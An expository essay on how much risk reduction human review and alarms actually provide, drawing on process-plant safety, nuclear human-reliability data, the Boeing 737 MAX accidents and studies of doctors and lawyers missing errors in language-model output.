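Practitioners disagree widely about how much credit to give alarms as safeguards. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) describes a survey of more than 200 safety practitioners and reports that some companies give alarms no credit, while others allow a risk reduction factor of up to 100. Stauffer's *Industry Benchmark Survey on Alarms as Safeguards and Independent Protection Layers (IPLs)* gives the breakdown: 10% of respondents took no credit, about 35% took a factor above 1 but below 10, and 43% took exactly 10. If everyone answered the question, roughly 12% took a factor above 10.

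One argument for giving an operator's action no credit is that human reliability is hard to measure. Chambers and Pearson report that human factors specialists at the UK safety regulator and its laboratory consider operators less predictable than equipment, because human performance varies from hour to hour and from person to person. A long-term average may therefore be a poor guide to how a tired operator will perform at the end of a night shift. Bridges and Clark say that some companies refuse the credit partly because error rates are hard to estimate and measure.

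Bridges replies that instruments fail too, and that an operator, unlike most instruments, can recognise a false alarm and avoid shutting down the plant unnecessarily. This is a good reason to have an operator, but it is a different benefit from preventing accidents. An operator who often dismisses false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

The usual factor of 10 is a compromise. It assumes a simple, well-documented action and clear signs that the action is needed, according to an article from AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute. A poor layer can fail close to half the time, and then it no longer counts as a protection layer. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot asks whether companies do enough to ensure that operators achieve the 90% success rate implied by a factor of 10. That rate requires a working instrument and an alarm that nobody has disabled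 or suppressed, and sometimes two operators both have to respond correctly.

Under the UK Health and Safety Executive's guidance, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a plant can claim that an alarm and its operator reduce risk by a factor of up to 10 as a low-integrity function. If it claims more than 10, the whole arrangement of alarm, operator and valve counts as a safety instrumented system. The plant must then manage it to the much stricter standard for such systems, as it would an automatic shutdown.

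Some claims that risk is reduced by a factor of 100 count a person and a machine together. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* notes that plants often use an alarm together with an automatic safety function, since the operator should never be the last defence against serious harm. HSE's *Control systems* gives 0.1 as the typical failure probability for an operator in a well-designed system. Frederickson gives 0.01 for a trained person under no stress but 0.5 to 1.0 for a person under stress, so a stressed operator reduces risk by a factor of at most 2.

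Calculation can produce almost any figure in this range. Bridges and Clark estimate how likely an operator is to fail to respond correctly to a dangerously hot chemical tank. They start with a failure probability of 0.01 and multiply it by factors for stress, communication, feedback and how often the alarm occurs. The result is 0.047 if a control-room operator has to contact a colleague in the field, and 0.005 if the operator can turn on the water from the control room and watch the effect on video. The design change reduces the estimated failure probability by a factor of about ten without any change in the operator's skill.

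The formula also gives a higher failure probability when alarms are rarer. It multiplies the probability by the fourth root of 12/n, where n is the number of alarms a year. In the example the alarm sounds about twice a year. If it sounded once in ten years, the estimate would roughly double, to 0.1. Operators of a well-protected plant get less practice with the events they are there to stop. People who supervise a reliable AI system could have the same problem.

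### Why time limits the credit

An operator who needs ten minutes to find the right valve cannot stop a tank from bursting after five. Bridges and Clark compare the time needed to detect the problem, diagnose it and complete the response with the longest delay the plant can safely allow. They normally accept a failure probability of 0.1 for the operator only if that limit is at least 20 minutes, though they say some companies accept 10 or even 5 minutes when everything happens in the control room. Specialists who do a full human reliability analysis often use 0.01 when the limit is above 40 minutes. Bridges later suggested limits of more than 10 minutes for work in the plant and more than 5 in the control room. He also said the limit should normally be no more than half the time the process takes to become dangerous.

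Nuclear regulators have been more cautious. In *Early initiation of safety systems*, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises its inspectors that automatic systems should keep a facility safe for about 30 minutes without anyone needing to start, adjust or stop them. Stress and confusion are likely to be greatest during that time. Operators may still act, and the guidance covers such actions, but the basic design should not rely on them.

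The United States has found it harder to settle on a number. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began considering a time criterion in 1978, when existing reactors already relied on operators in some emergencies, according to its *Item B-17*. The American Nuclear Society then developed a standard of minimum response times. According to an early report published by the NRC, the society acknowledged in its draft that it lacked an adequate database but that designers needed some guidance. A later edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), set times that an operator action had to meet to receive credit. According to a letter published by the NRC, the commission's advisory committee advised against relying on the standard to settle the question because nobody had made its technical basis available for review.

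Meanwhile, NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) alerted reactor operators that more plants had recently been crediting people with actions previously done automatically. The current standard, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), includes methods for calculating, validating and tracking how long such actions take, so the evidence is specific to the plant and someone has to keep it up to date.

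The best-known estimates of how time affects operators come from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1983), often called the THERP handbook after the method it describes. For a control-room team facing a single abnormal event, their central estimates are as follows:

| Time after the event becomes apparent | Chance that the team has not diagnosed it | Risk reduction factor if diagnosis were the only step |
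|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 | 10 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 | 100 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

These are largely expert judgments, and Bridges and Clark point out their limits. The estimates assume good working conditions, regular practice and no other alarms. Nuclear control rooms also have several people who can respond, while many chemical plants have fewer. The team still has to act after the diagnosis, so the last column overstates the benefit.

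More time also helps only when people have a way to use it. A reactor team can look at other instruments, discuss what they see and check whether an explanation fits. A user who doesn't recognize the command in an agent's permission prompt will understand it no better after an hour unless he investigates it.

### Checking another person's work

An alarm tells an operator that something is wrong. A reviewer who checks a finished piece of work usually has no such signal, and most of the work is fine. Swain and Guttmann treat this as a separate task and estimate how often the checker misses another person's error:

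| Kind of check | Chance of missing the error | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check with a written list or procedure | 0.1 | 10 |
| Routine check without written material | 0.2 | 5 |
| Special one-off check, with something to put the checker on alert | 0.05 | 20 |
| Check that requires active work, such as taking a measurement | 0.01 | 100 |
| Check by the second member of a two-person team, or by a second checker, on a routine task | 0.5 | 2 |
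| Check of equipment that affects the checker's own safety | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The error is typically a valve in the wrong position or a missing tag, so the checker can compare what is there with what should be there. The handbook also gives most of these figures an uncertainty factor of five in each direction, so the true value for a routine check with a list could plausibly lie between 0.02 and 0.5. At the low end, the check would reduce risk by a factor of 50, and at the high end by a factor of 2.

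In these estimates, checkers do best when they have to produce their own result or would be hurt by a mistake, and worst when they watch a colleague do something routine. A reviewer who reads an AI-written summary and clicks "approve" is more like someone watching a colleague than someone taking a new measurement. But we can't use the estimates to work out how often that reviewer would miss an error, because an error in fluent text may be much harder to see than a valve in the wrong position.

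A second checker reduces risk less than multiplying the two people's error rates would suggest. Chambers and Pearson describe an analysis submitted after the Buncefield explosion in which one operator read a tank's level from a gauge and another confirmed it by dipping the tank. The analyst gave each a 0.001 chance of error and multiplied them to get one in a million. Chambers and Pearson object that the figures lacked adequate support, and that two people who work together at the same site are unlikely to make errors independently.

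Swain and Guttmann provide formulas for this. If *p* is the second person's usual chance of error, the chance after the first has already made one is:

- (1 + 19*p*) / 20 with low dependence
- (1 + 6*p*) / 7 with moderate dependence
- (1 + *p*) / 2 with high dependence
- 1 with complete dependence

If the analyst's figure of 0.001 is used in these formulas, a second operator with low dependence would miss about 5% of the first one's errors, and both would fail about 51 times in a million. With high dependence, the second would miss half, and both would fail about 500 times in a million. Even low dependence therefore makes joint failure about 50 times as likely as claimed. A person who reads an AI system's explanation before checking its answer can also depend on the system being checked.

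### Warnings on medical devices

Makers of medical devices often have to decide whether a warning makes a product safer. For example, a nurse who types an extra zero into an infusion pump could give a patient ten times the intended dose. The manufacturer could make the pump reject such doses, add an alarm, or print a warning in the manual. The printed warning is the cheapest option, but it works only if the nurse reads it, remembers it and acts on it.

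Annex I of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, sets an order of priority for managing risks. Manufacturers must first remove or reduce risks through safe design. Where they cannot eliminate a risk, they must take suitable protective measures, including alarms if necessary. Safety information, such as warnings, and training for users come third. Manufacturers must also tell users about any risks that remain.

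For several years, Europe was stricter about counting warnings as risk reduction. The international standard for managing device risks, ISO 14971, treats safety information as one way to control risk. But the European version published in 2012 included an annex comparing the standard with the EU directives then in force, which required manufacturers to inform users of the risks left after all protective measures. According to the annex, this information could not reduce those risks further, and manufacturers were not to claim any reduction for it. If a pump's design and alarms left a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious overdose, the manufacturer had to keep using that figure, whatever warnings the manual contained.

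This rule was simple and hard to abuse, but it went too far in some cases. A clear instruction to connect a tube in a particular way can prevent injuries, and a manufacturer can test whether nurses follow it. The 2017 regulation lists safety information among the measures for controlling risk, which undermines the earlier argument based on the directives' wording. The European version of the current standard, from 2019, no longer includes the blanket ban. Manufacturers may count safety information, but they must verify that their risk controls are effective, and they cannot use a warning instead of a safer design when one is possible.

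An instruction such as "Close the clamp before removing the tube" gives a nurse a way to prevent a particular harm, while a disclosure such as "This device may deliver an incorrect dose" reports a danger without offering any way to avoid it. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is much closer to a disclosure, and its effect on users would need testing before anyone could count it as risk reduction.

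### Software that a human can interrupt

The US Department of Defense builds the possibility of human intervention into its safety standard for weapons and other military systems, MIL-STD-882E. The department published this edition in 2012 and amended it in 2023. Engineers rate each software function for the severity of the harm it could contribute to, and for how much control it has. The control categories, in simplified form, are:

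| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no possibility of planned detection and intervention in time to prevent an accident |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or provides information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazard |
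| 4, influential | Provides safety-related information, but no operator action is necessary to avoid an accident |
| 5, no safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and provides no safety-related information |

A matrix combines the category with the severity of a possible failure to set how thoroughly engineers must examine the software. If a failure could kill someone, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code of functions in categories 1 and 2, and test their safety in depth. They don't have to analyse the code in category 3, or either the code or the design in category 4.

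For potentially fatal failures, moving from category 1 to category 2 does not reduce the work, so a system gets no credit for an operator who must react immediately to a display. Category 3 requires redundant, independent safeguards as well as a person who confirms each command. An AI agent that asks permission before every action meets the confirmation requirement, but it lacks the required redundancy if the user is the only safeguard.

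But engineers assign the category from the system's structure. They do not have to estimate how often the human fails, which a layer of protection analysis would require. This is sensible for software, whose failure rate they usually cannot calculate, but two systems can have the same category even if one system's operator catches nearly every fault and the other's catches very few.

Van Eikema Hommes describes a cautious approach for cars that relies on severity alone, similar to that of the aviation software standard DO-178C. This approach removes the adjustment for human control, but engineers may already have assumed a human response when they decided how severe a failure would be, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

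### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, so a wrong reading from that sensor could make it push the nose down unnecessarily.

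The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's analysis of this possibility in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, pull back on the control column, and use the electric trim switches to return the stabiliser to its proper position. If necessary, they would follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser and switch off its electric motor. Boeing expected none of this to require exceptional skill or strength.

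Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed a manufacturer to count on the correct response if the crew could overcome the failure in the time available without exceptional skill or strength, and without neglecting other safety tasks. Chemical plants instead assume that one response in ten will fail.

Rating the failure as major rather than catastrophic raised the allowed failure rate about 10,000-fold. By the usual benchmarks, a major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one may happen no more than once in a billion hours and must not result from any single fault. If unintended activation would destroy the aircraft unless the pilots intervened, the lower rating made sense only if they failed no more than about once in 10,000 activations. Boeing did not explicitly claim a risk reduction factor of 10,000, but its rating relied on something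 close to it. The rating also allowed the system to depend on a single sensor.

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The NTSB found that these tests did not reproduce the false sensor reading that could set MCAS off. On the real aircraft, the same false reading would also trigger a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so airline pilots would have to deal with several problems at once instead of the one the test pilots faced.

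On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia faced this combination. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they eventually switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. The control column shook for most of the flight, the instruments disagreed, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the trim switches, but the system could start again five seconds after he stopped trimming. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew did not know why this was happening. They did not switch off the stabiliser's motor, which would have stopped it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

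Boeing and the FAA then reminded airlines of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced another false sensor reading shortly after take-off. They did switch off the stabiliser's motor, but the aircraft was already flying very fast, with its engines still at take-off power, and they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force on the tail. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

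The two flights failed at different steps of the five-part formula. The Lion Air crew noticed that the nose was dropping but did not identify the remedy. The Ethiopian crew identified the remedy, but too late for it to work well enough. An analysis limited to whether pilots would notice the movement would have missed both failures.

If crews failed only once in 10,000 activations, as assumed, the chance of two failures in the three known flights would be about 3 in 100 million. Three flights are far too few to estimate the true rate, but they are enough to reject that one. Boeing also had an earlier warning. The US House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that the company had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic.

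In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX wherever the company had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly to unexpected flight-control movements. Boeing would have to consider every alert the pilots might face and, where needed, change the design, procedures or training. The NTSB wanted the same done for other large passenger aircraft certified in the United States, and asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators to consider doing so too. It also called for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for rules requiring manufacturers to use them. Finally, it called for standards for cockpit tools that help pilots work out which failure matters most, and for a requirement that aircraft have such tools.

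Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and to stay off if they disagreed significantly. MCAS can now activate only once for each genuine high-nose event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The FAA also required revised procedures and simulator training. European regulators approved the return in January 2021, after taking part in simulator evaluations with their American, Canadian and Brazilian counterparts, using airline pilots of varying experience.

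The most important changes reduced how often pilots would have to rescue the aircraft and made the rescue easier. Better training alone would have left them dependent on a single sensor. The redesign still relies on pilots to handle some failures, but they no longer have to counter repeated commands from a system they may never have heard of.

In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose to the FAA any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's direct command. It also set a deadline after which new airliners would need a modern crew-alerting system, but in 2022 it exempted the two remaining versions of the 737 MAX. In return, it required Boeing to add a further check on the sensor readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, including on aircraft already in service.

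In August 2024 the FAA revised its rules for assessing the safety of aircraft systems. The revised rules require manufacturers, among other things, to limit the risk from hidden faults that leave an aircraft one more failure away from catastrophe. This strengthens the requirements for equipment but does not provide a measured failure rate for pilots.

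## Whether reviewers notice errors in text written by a language model

A language model writes wrong answers in the same confident, grammatical prose as right ones. Reviewers therefore usually get no warning that the text contains an error and no sign of where to look for it.

An American lawyer's brief appealing the denial of a Social Security claim cited cases such as *Brown v. Colvin*, each with a case number and the initials of a federal judge in Arizona. The judges were real, but three of the cases did not exist (Cronkite News, 2025). The judge who sanctioned the lawyer found that 12 of the brief's 19 citations were fabricated, misleading or unsupported. A reader could not have identified the made-up cases from the brief alone, because their names looked like those of real cases.

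A reviewer of text written by a language model first has to suspect an error, then find out what the text should have said, and then correct it. The second step can be the hardest, because people often ask a model about things they do not know themselves.

Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person acts on incorrect output from the system, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the output leaves out something important. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, predicted that doctors would make both, and gave the example of a doctor who starts HIV treatment too early on a model's advice. Omissions are harder for a reviewer to notice than false statements, because the reviewer has to think of the missing point unprompted.

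Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking or to miss problems it fails to flag. It seems plausible that fluent prose makes the bias stronger, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly. The available experiments show how people handle faulty text from a model, but not how much the writing style adds to the difficulty of noticing errors.

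### Doctors who received bad advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary reference material. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps.

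Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group.

The 73.3% score covers all six cases, including the three with sound advice, so it is not the share of errors these physicians caught. If it were, they would reduce risk by a factor of nearly 4. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the rest could not catch errors they never read. Some who did consult it may have reached the right diagnosis from their own knowledge without noticing that ChatGPT disagreed.

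A rough calculation gives the accuracy of the physicians who consulted ChatGPT when its advice was flawed. Suppose the group with flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three cases where their advice was sound. Their first-choice diagnosis would then have been right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, because 90.5% and 61.7% average to their overall score of 76.1%. If the 30% who did not consult ChatGPT were right 90.5% of the time on those cases, the physicians who did consult it would have been right only about 49% of the time.

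Even 49% would not be a catch rate, since some of these physicians might have got the diagnosis wrong without any advice. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the gap could exist because good advice helped the others. The trial does measure how much worse physicians do when some of the advice is bad, and it shows that 20 hours of training did not protect them from this. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) has since tested whether warning cues help.

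The trial did not compare ChatGPT's mistakes with a human colleague's, which might mislead doctors just as much. The result by itself is also not a reason to keep AI out of medicine. If an adviser is right more often than the doctor, a doctor who defers will make fewer mistakes overall, even though some of the adviser's errors get through. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so more deference would probably have helped on those cases.

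The risk reduction credited to oversight should depend only on cases in which the model is wrong. A doctor who accepts everything from a model that is right 95% of the time may treat patients better than she would alone, but she stops none of its errors, so her risk reduction factor is 1. The patients' gain comes entirely from the model's accuracy, and crediting it to her as well would count it twice. If bad human advice misleads doctors just as much, the problem is how people review advice from any source. Swain and Guttmann's estimates for nuclear plants also suggest this, since they expected the second member of a two-person team to miss half of a colleague's errors.

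### Doctors who checked drafted replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring a catch rate. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physicians could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors, which are listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One gave the wrong name for a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

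For any given error in the AI-drafted patient messages, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address it adequately, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). The catch rate was therefore 25% to 35%, which gives a risk reduction factor of 1.3 to 1.5. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four.

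These rates are uncertain because the sample was small. If 7 out of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 15% to 59%. But even a 59% catch rate would reduce the number of errors that get through by a factor of only about 2.4, so a factor of 10 is very implausible for errors like these.

The omissions were hard to catch. Only 5 of the 20 physicians flagged the child's ketoacidosis, although the message described textbook signs of it. The false statements were not much easier to catch, and no more than 7 physicians corrected either one. Physicians could easily miss a written error if they had no reason to check that line.

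For each faulty draft, 7 to 9 of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent it unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least 4 must have edited the draft and left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as evidence of careful review would wrongly count these physicians as careful reviewers.

It is difficult to learn much about whether doctors notice errors from how they use AI-drafted replies to patients in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In pilots with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before they could be sent. Doctors who ignore most drafts are not accepting them blindly, so the pilots are more reassuring than Biro's simulation. But researchers commonly measured the editing by message length and how much of the text changed, and neither measure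 shows whether a doctor removed a dangerous error or only shortened the greeting.

Some evidence from real clinics also suggests that doctors keep their own judgment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that supports patients' visits to specialists. If doctors had adopted the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without its help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which the researchers call compelling evidence against direct adoption. However, the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually agreed with what the doctors would have written anyway, and the comparison does not show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

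Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' attention may have slipped because most of the drafts were fine. After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. In the experiment, 4 in 18 drafts were faulty. A model good enough for routine use should make serious errors less often, so its reviewers would have even less reason to expect one.

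### Where review worked

The best evidence that people can correct machine-written text comes from speech recognition, an older technology. In 2016, many American doctors dictated their notes to speech-recognition software, then reviewed and signed the text after a professional transcriptionist had edited it. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) compared 217 such notes by 144 doctors with the original recordings at each stage. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care.

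| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | Reduction in errors at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | – |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | Factor of 11 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | Factor of 2 |

The two reviews together cut the number of significant errors by a factor of 22. The number of notes with at least one such error fell by only a factor of 8, because a note with several errors still counts until all of them are removed. By either measure, the transcriptionists did far better than Biro's physicians. They removed about 91% of the significant errors in ordinary working documents, which meets the tenfold risk reduction that process plants usually credit to an operator.

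These are net figures, so a reviewer who corrected one mistake and introduced another would leave the count unchanged. Reviewers may therefore have caught somewhat more errors than the table shows. But the researchers consulted the transcriptionist's version when they prepared their own reference transcript from the audio, and could have repeated some of its mistakes. The two people whose only task was to mark errors also missed some. On a sample of 33 notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other had found, although most of their disagreements were over minor wording.

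The main difference from the medical drafts is that the reviewers knew, or could find out, what the text should have said. Transcriptionists could replay the recording, which settled almost every question. They needed it because some of the software's errors were fluent. In one note a doctor said "inadequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia", meaning that the tests could not rule out a tumour, and the software wrote "adequate evaluation". A reader without the recording would have no reason to suspect an error. Other mistakes were obvious, as when "which she would otherwise forget" became "which she would otherwise for gas that", but a modern language model seldom makes mistakes that obvious.

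The doctors had dictated the notes themselves, but typically signed them about a day after the transcriptionist returned them, so they were often relying on memory. They removed about half of the remaining significant errors. This was a second check, after competent transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors, so the result doesn't show what share a doctor would catch when reviewing raw software output alone.

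Some doctors seem to have hardly read the notes they signed. When transcriptionists could not make out a passage, they left a blank with question marks to show the doctor where to fill in the missing words. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

Omissions were again a little harder to correct. Between the software's output and the signed notes, missing words or phrases fell by a factor of 21, and all other errors by a factor of 27. One doctor prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software left out "as needed", which turned an optional dose into a scheduled one, and neither reviewer put it back.

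The AI scribe, today's equivalent of dictation, listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The doctor was in the room, so in principle the same advantage applies. But *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* describes a physician who assumed the tool was accurate even for visits in languages the physician did not speak. The physician's signature on those notes looks the same as any other, although it provides no check on what the patient said.

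### Invented citations

Court cases provide evidence from outside experiments. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, lawyers filed a document citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they supplied copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them $5,000. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects such decisions from around the world. It contained 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

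Nobody can calculate a catch rate from Charlotin's database, because it includes a case mainly when a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material. It leaves out every false citation that a lawyer removed before filing, and every one that both the court and the other side missed. For example, 2,334 faulty drafts would remain if people had corrected half of 4,668 or 99% of 233,400, but the risk reduction factor would be 2 in the first case and 100 in the second.

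Charlotin does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. He counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, reviewers have fewer errors to catch, which lowers the risk but does not show that they catch a larger share. A plant analyst would record this as a lower frequency of the initial fault and would not change the operator's failure probability.

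Many of these filings also had no professional reviewer. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classifies 64% of his 100 entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers or their teams. He warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the overwhelming majority came from solo practices or small firms. Larger firms may check more carefully, or their lawyers may be better at keeping mistakes out of court judgments.

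Individual cases show how a review can fail even when the reviewer notices errors. In May 2026 a judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer who had used the chatbot Claude to write a brief. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk had spotted invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented. An experiment would have counted the clerk's review as a success, but the filed brief still contained errors because the lawyer left the correction to the same system that had made the mistake and nobody checked the new draft.

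Scientific papers allow a better count, because researchers can look up every reference in a large archive. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were fabricated. Moderators at journals and at preprint sites, where papers appear before peer review, caught only a fraction of them. A separate audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in biomedical papers, or about one in 24,000, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The audit counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four major databases. The two totals probably differ so much because the researchers used different methods and Yin also included preprint sites.

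The denominator in these audits is the number of published references, so they can't give a catch rate. That would require the number of invented references that authors, reviewers and editors saw, including those they removed. The audits do show that people often skip a check that would take a minute. An author who looked up each reference would find nearly all of the invented ones. Even after publication, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit.

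UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, which has not been peer reviewed, that found the newest models almost never invent references. That would nearly eliminate one of the easiest kinds of error to check for, so a larger share of the remaining errors would be ones that reviewers cannot settle with a search engine, such as citing a real paper that does not support the claim.

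### What makes an error catchable

The transcriptionists' results suggest that reviewers do best with a reliable source beside the text. Something similar happens with electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity that software often interprets. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of recordings in which the software had wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians could check the original tracing, which is a standard medical skill, and they rejected about three-quarters of the wrong diagnoses. They accepted the rest, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

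Reviewers can miss errors even with the source in view if the source is hard to interpret. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from AI. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience agreed with it about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, and the most experienced did so 45.5% of the time. Compared with accepting every wrong suggestion, even the most experienced group reduced errors by a factor of only 1.8. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test images, which is probably a far higher error rate than a working product would have.

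Checking also has to take less time than doing the work again. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones and concluded that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than they would writing the reply themselves. If so, doctors who check properly save no time, and a clinic that buys the tool should not plan on both the time saving and the full benefit of review.

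Different kinds of errors in legal citations need different checks. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes several kinds, including cases that do not exist, real cases under the wrong name, wrong page numbers and inexact quotations. Looking up a citation in a legal database shows whether the case exists. To check a quotation, someone has to open the decision and search for the words. To check whether the decision supports the lawyer's argument, someone has to read it and understand the law.

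The effect on the risk reduction factor can be worked out from an analysis by LawDistrict, a legal-forms company, of 3,609 documented errors in court filings. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that 53% of the errors were invented cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Suppose a reviewer faces this mix, all the errors are equally harmful, and every check she makes is perfect.

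| What the reviewer does | Errors caught | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up every citation | 53% | 2.1 |
| Also searches for every quotation | 73% | 3.7 |
| Also reads the decisions and spots two-thirds of the misrepresentations | 90% | 10 |

Errors in drafts may have a different mix, because these are the errors that people failed to remove and someone later found. But if the mix is similar, a firm could not credit a clerk who looked up every citation with a factor of 10 for the whole brief. It could reasonably credit her with a high factor for invented cases alone, if someone also tested her with planted fake citations. To catch misrepresented cases, the firm would need a reviewer who reads the decisions.

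## Whether users stop dangerous actions when an agent asks permission

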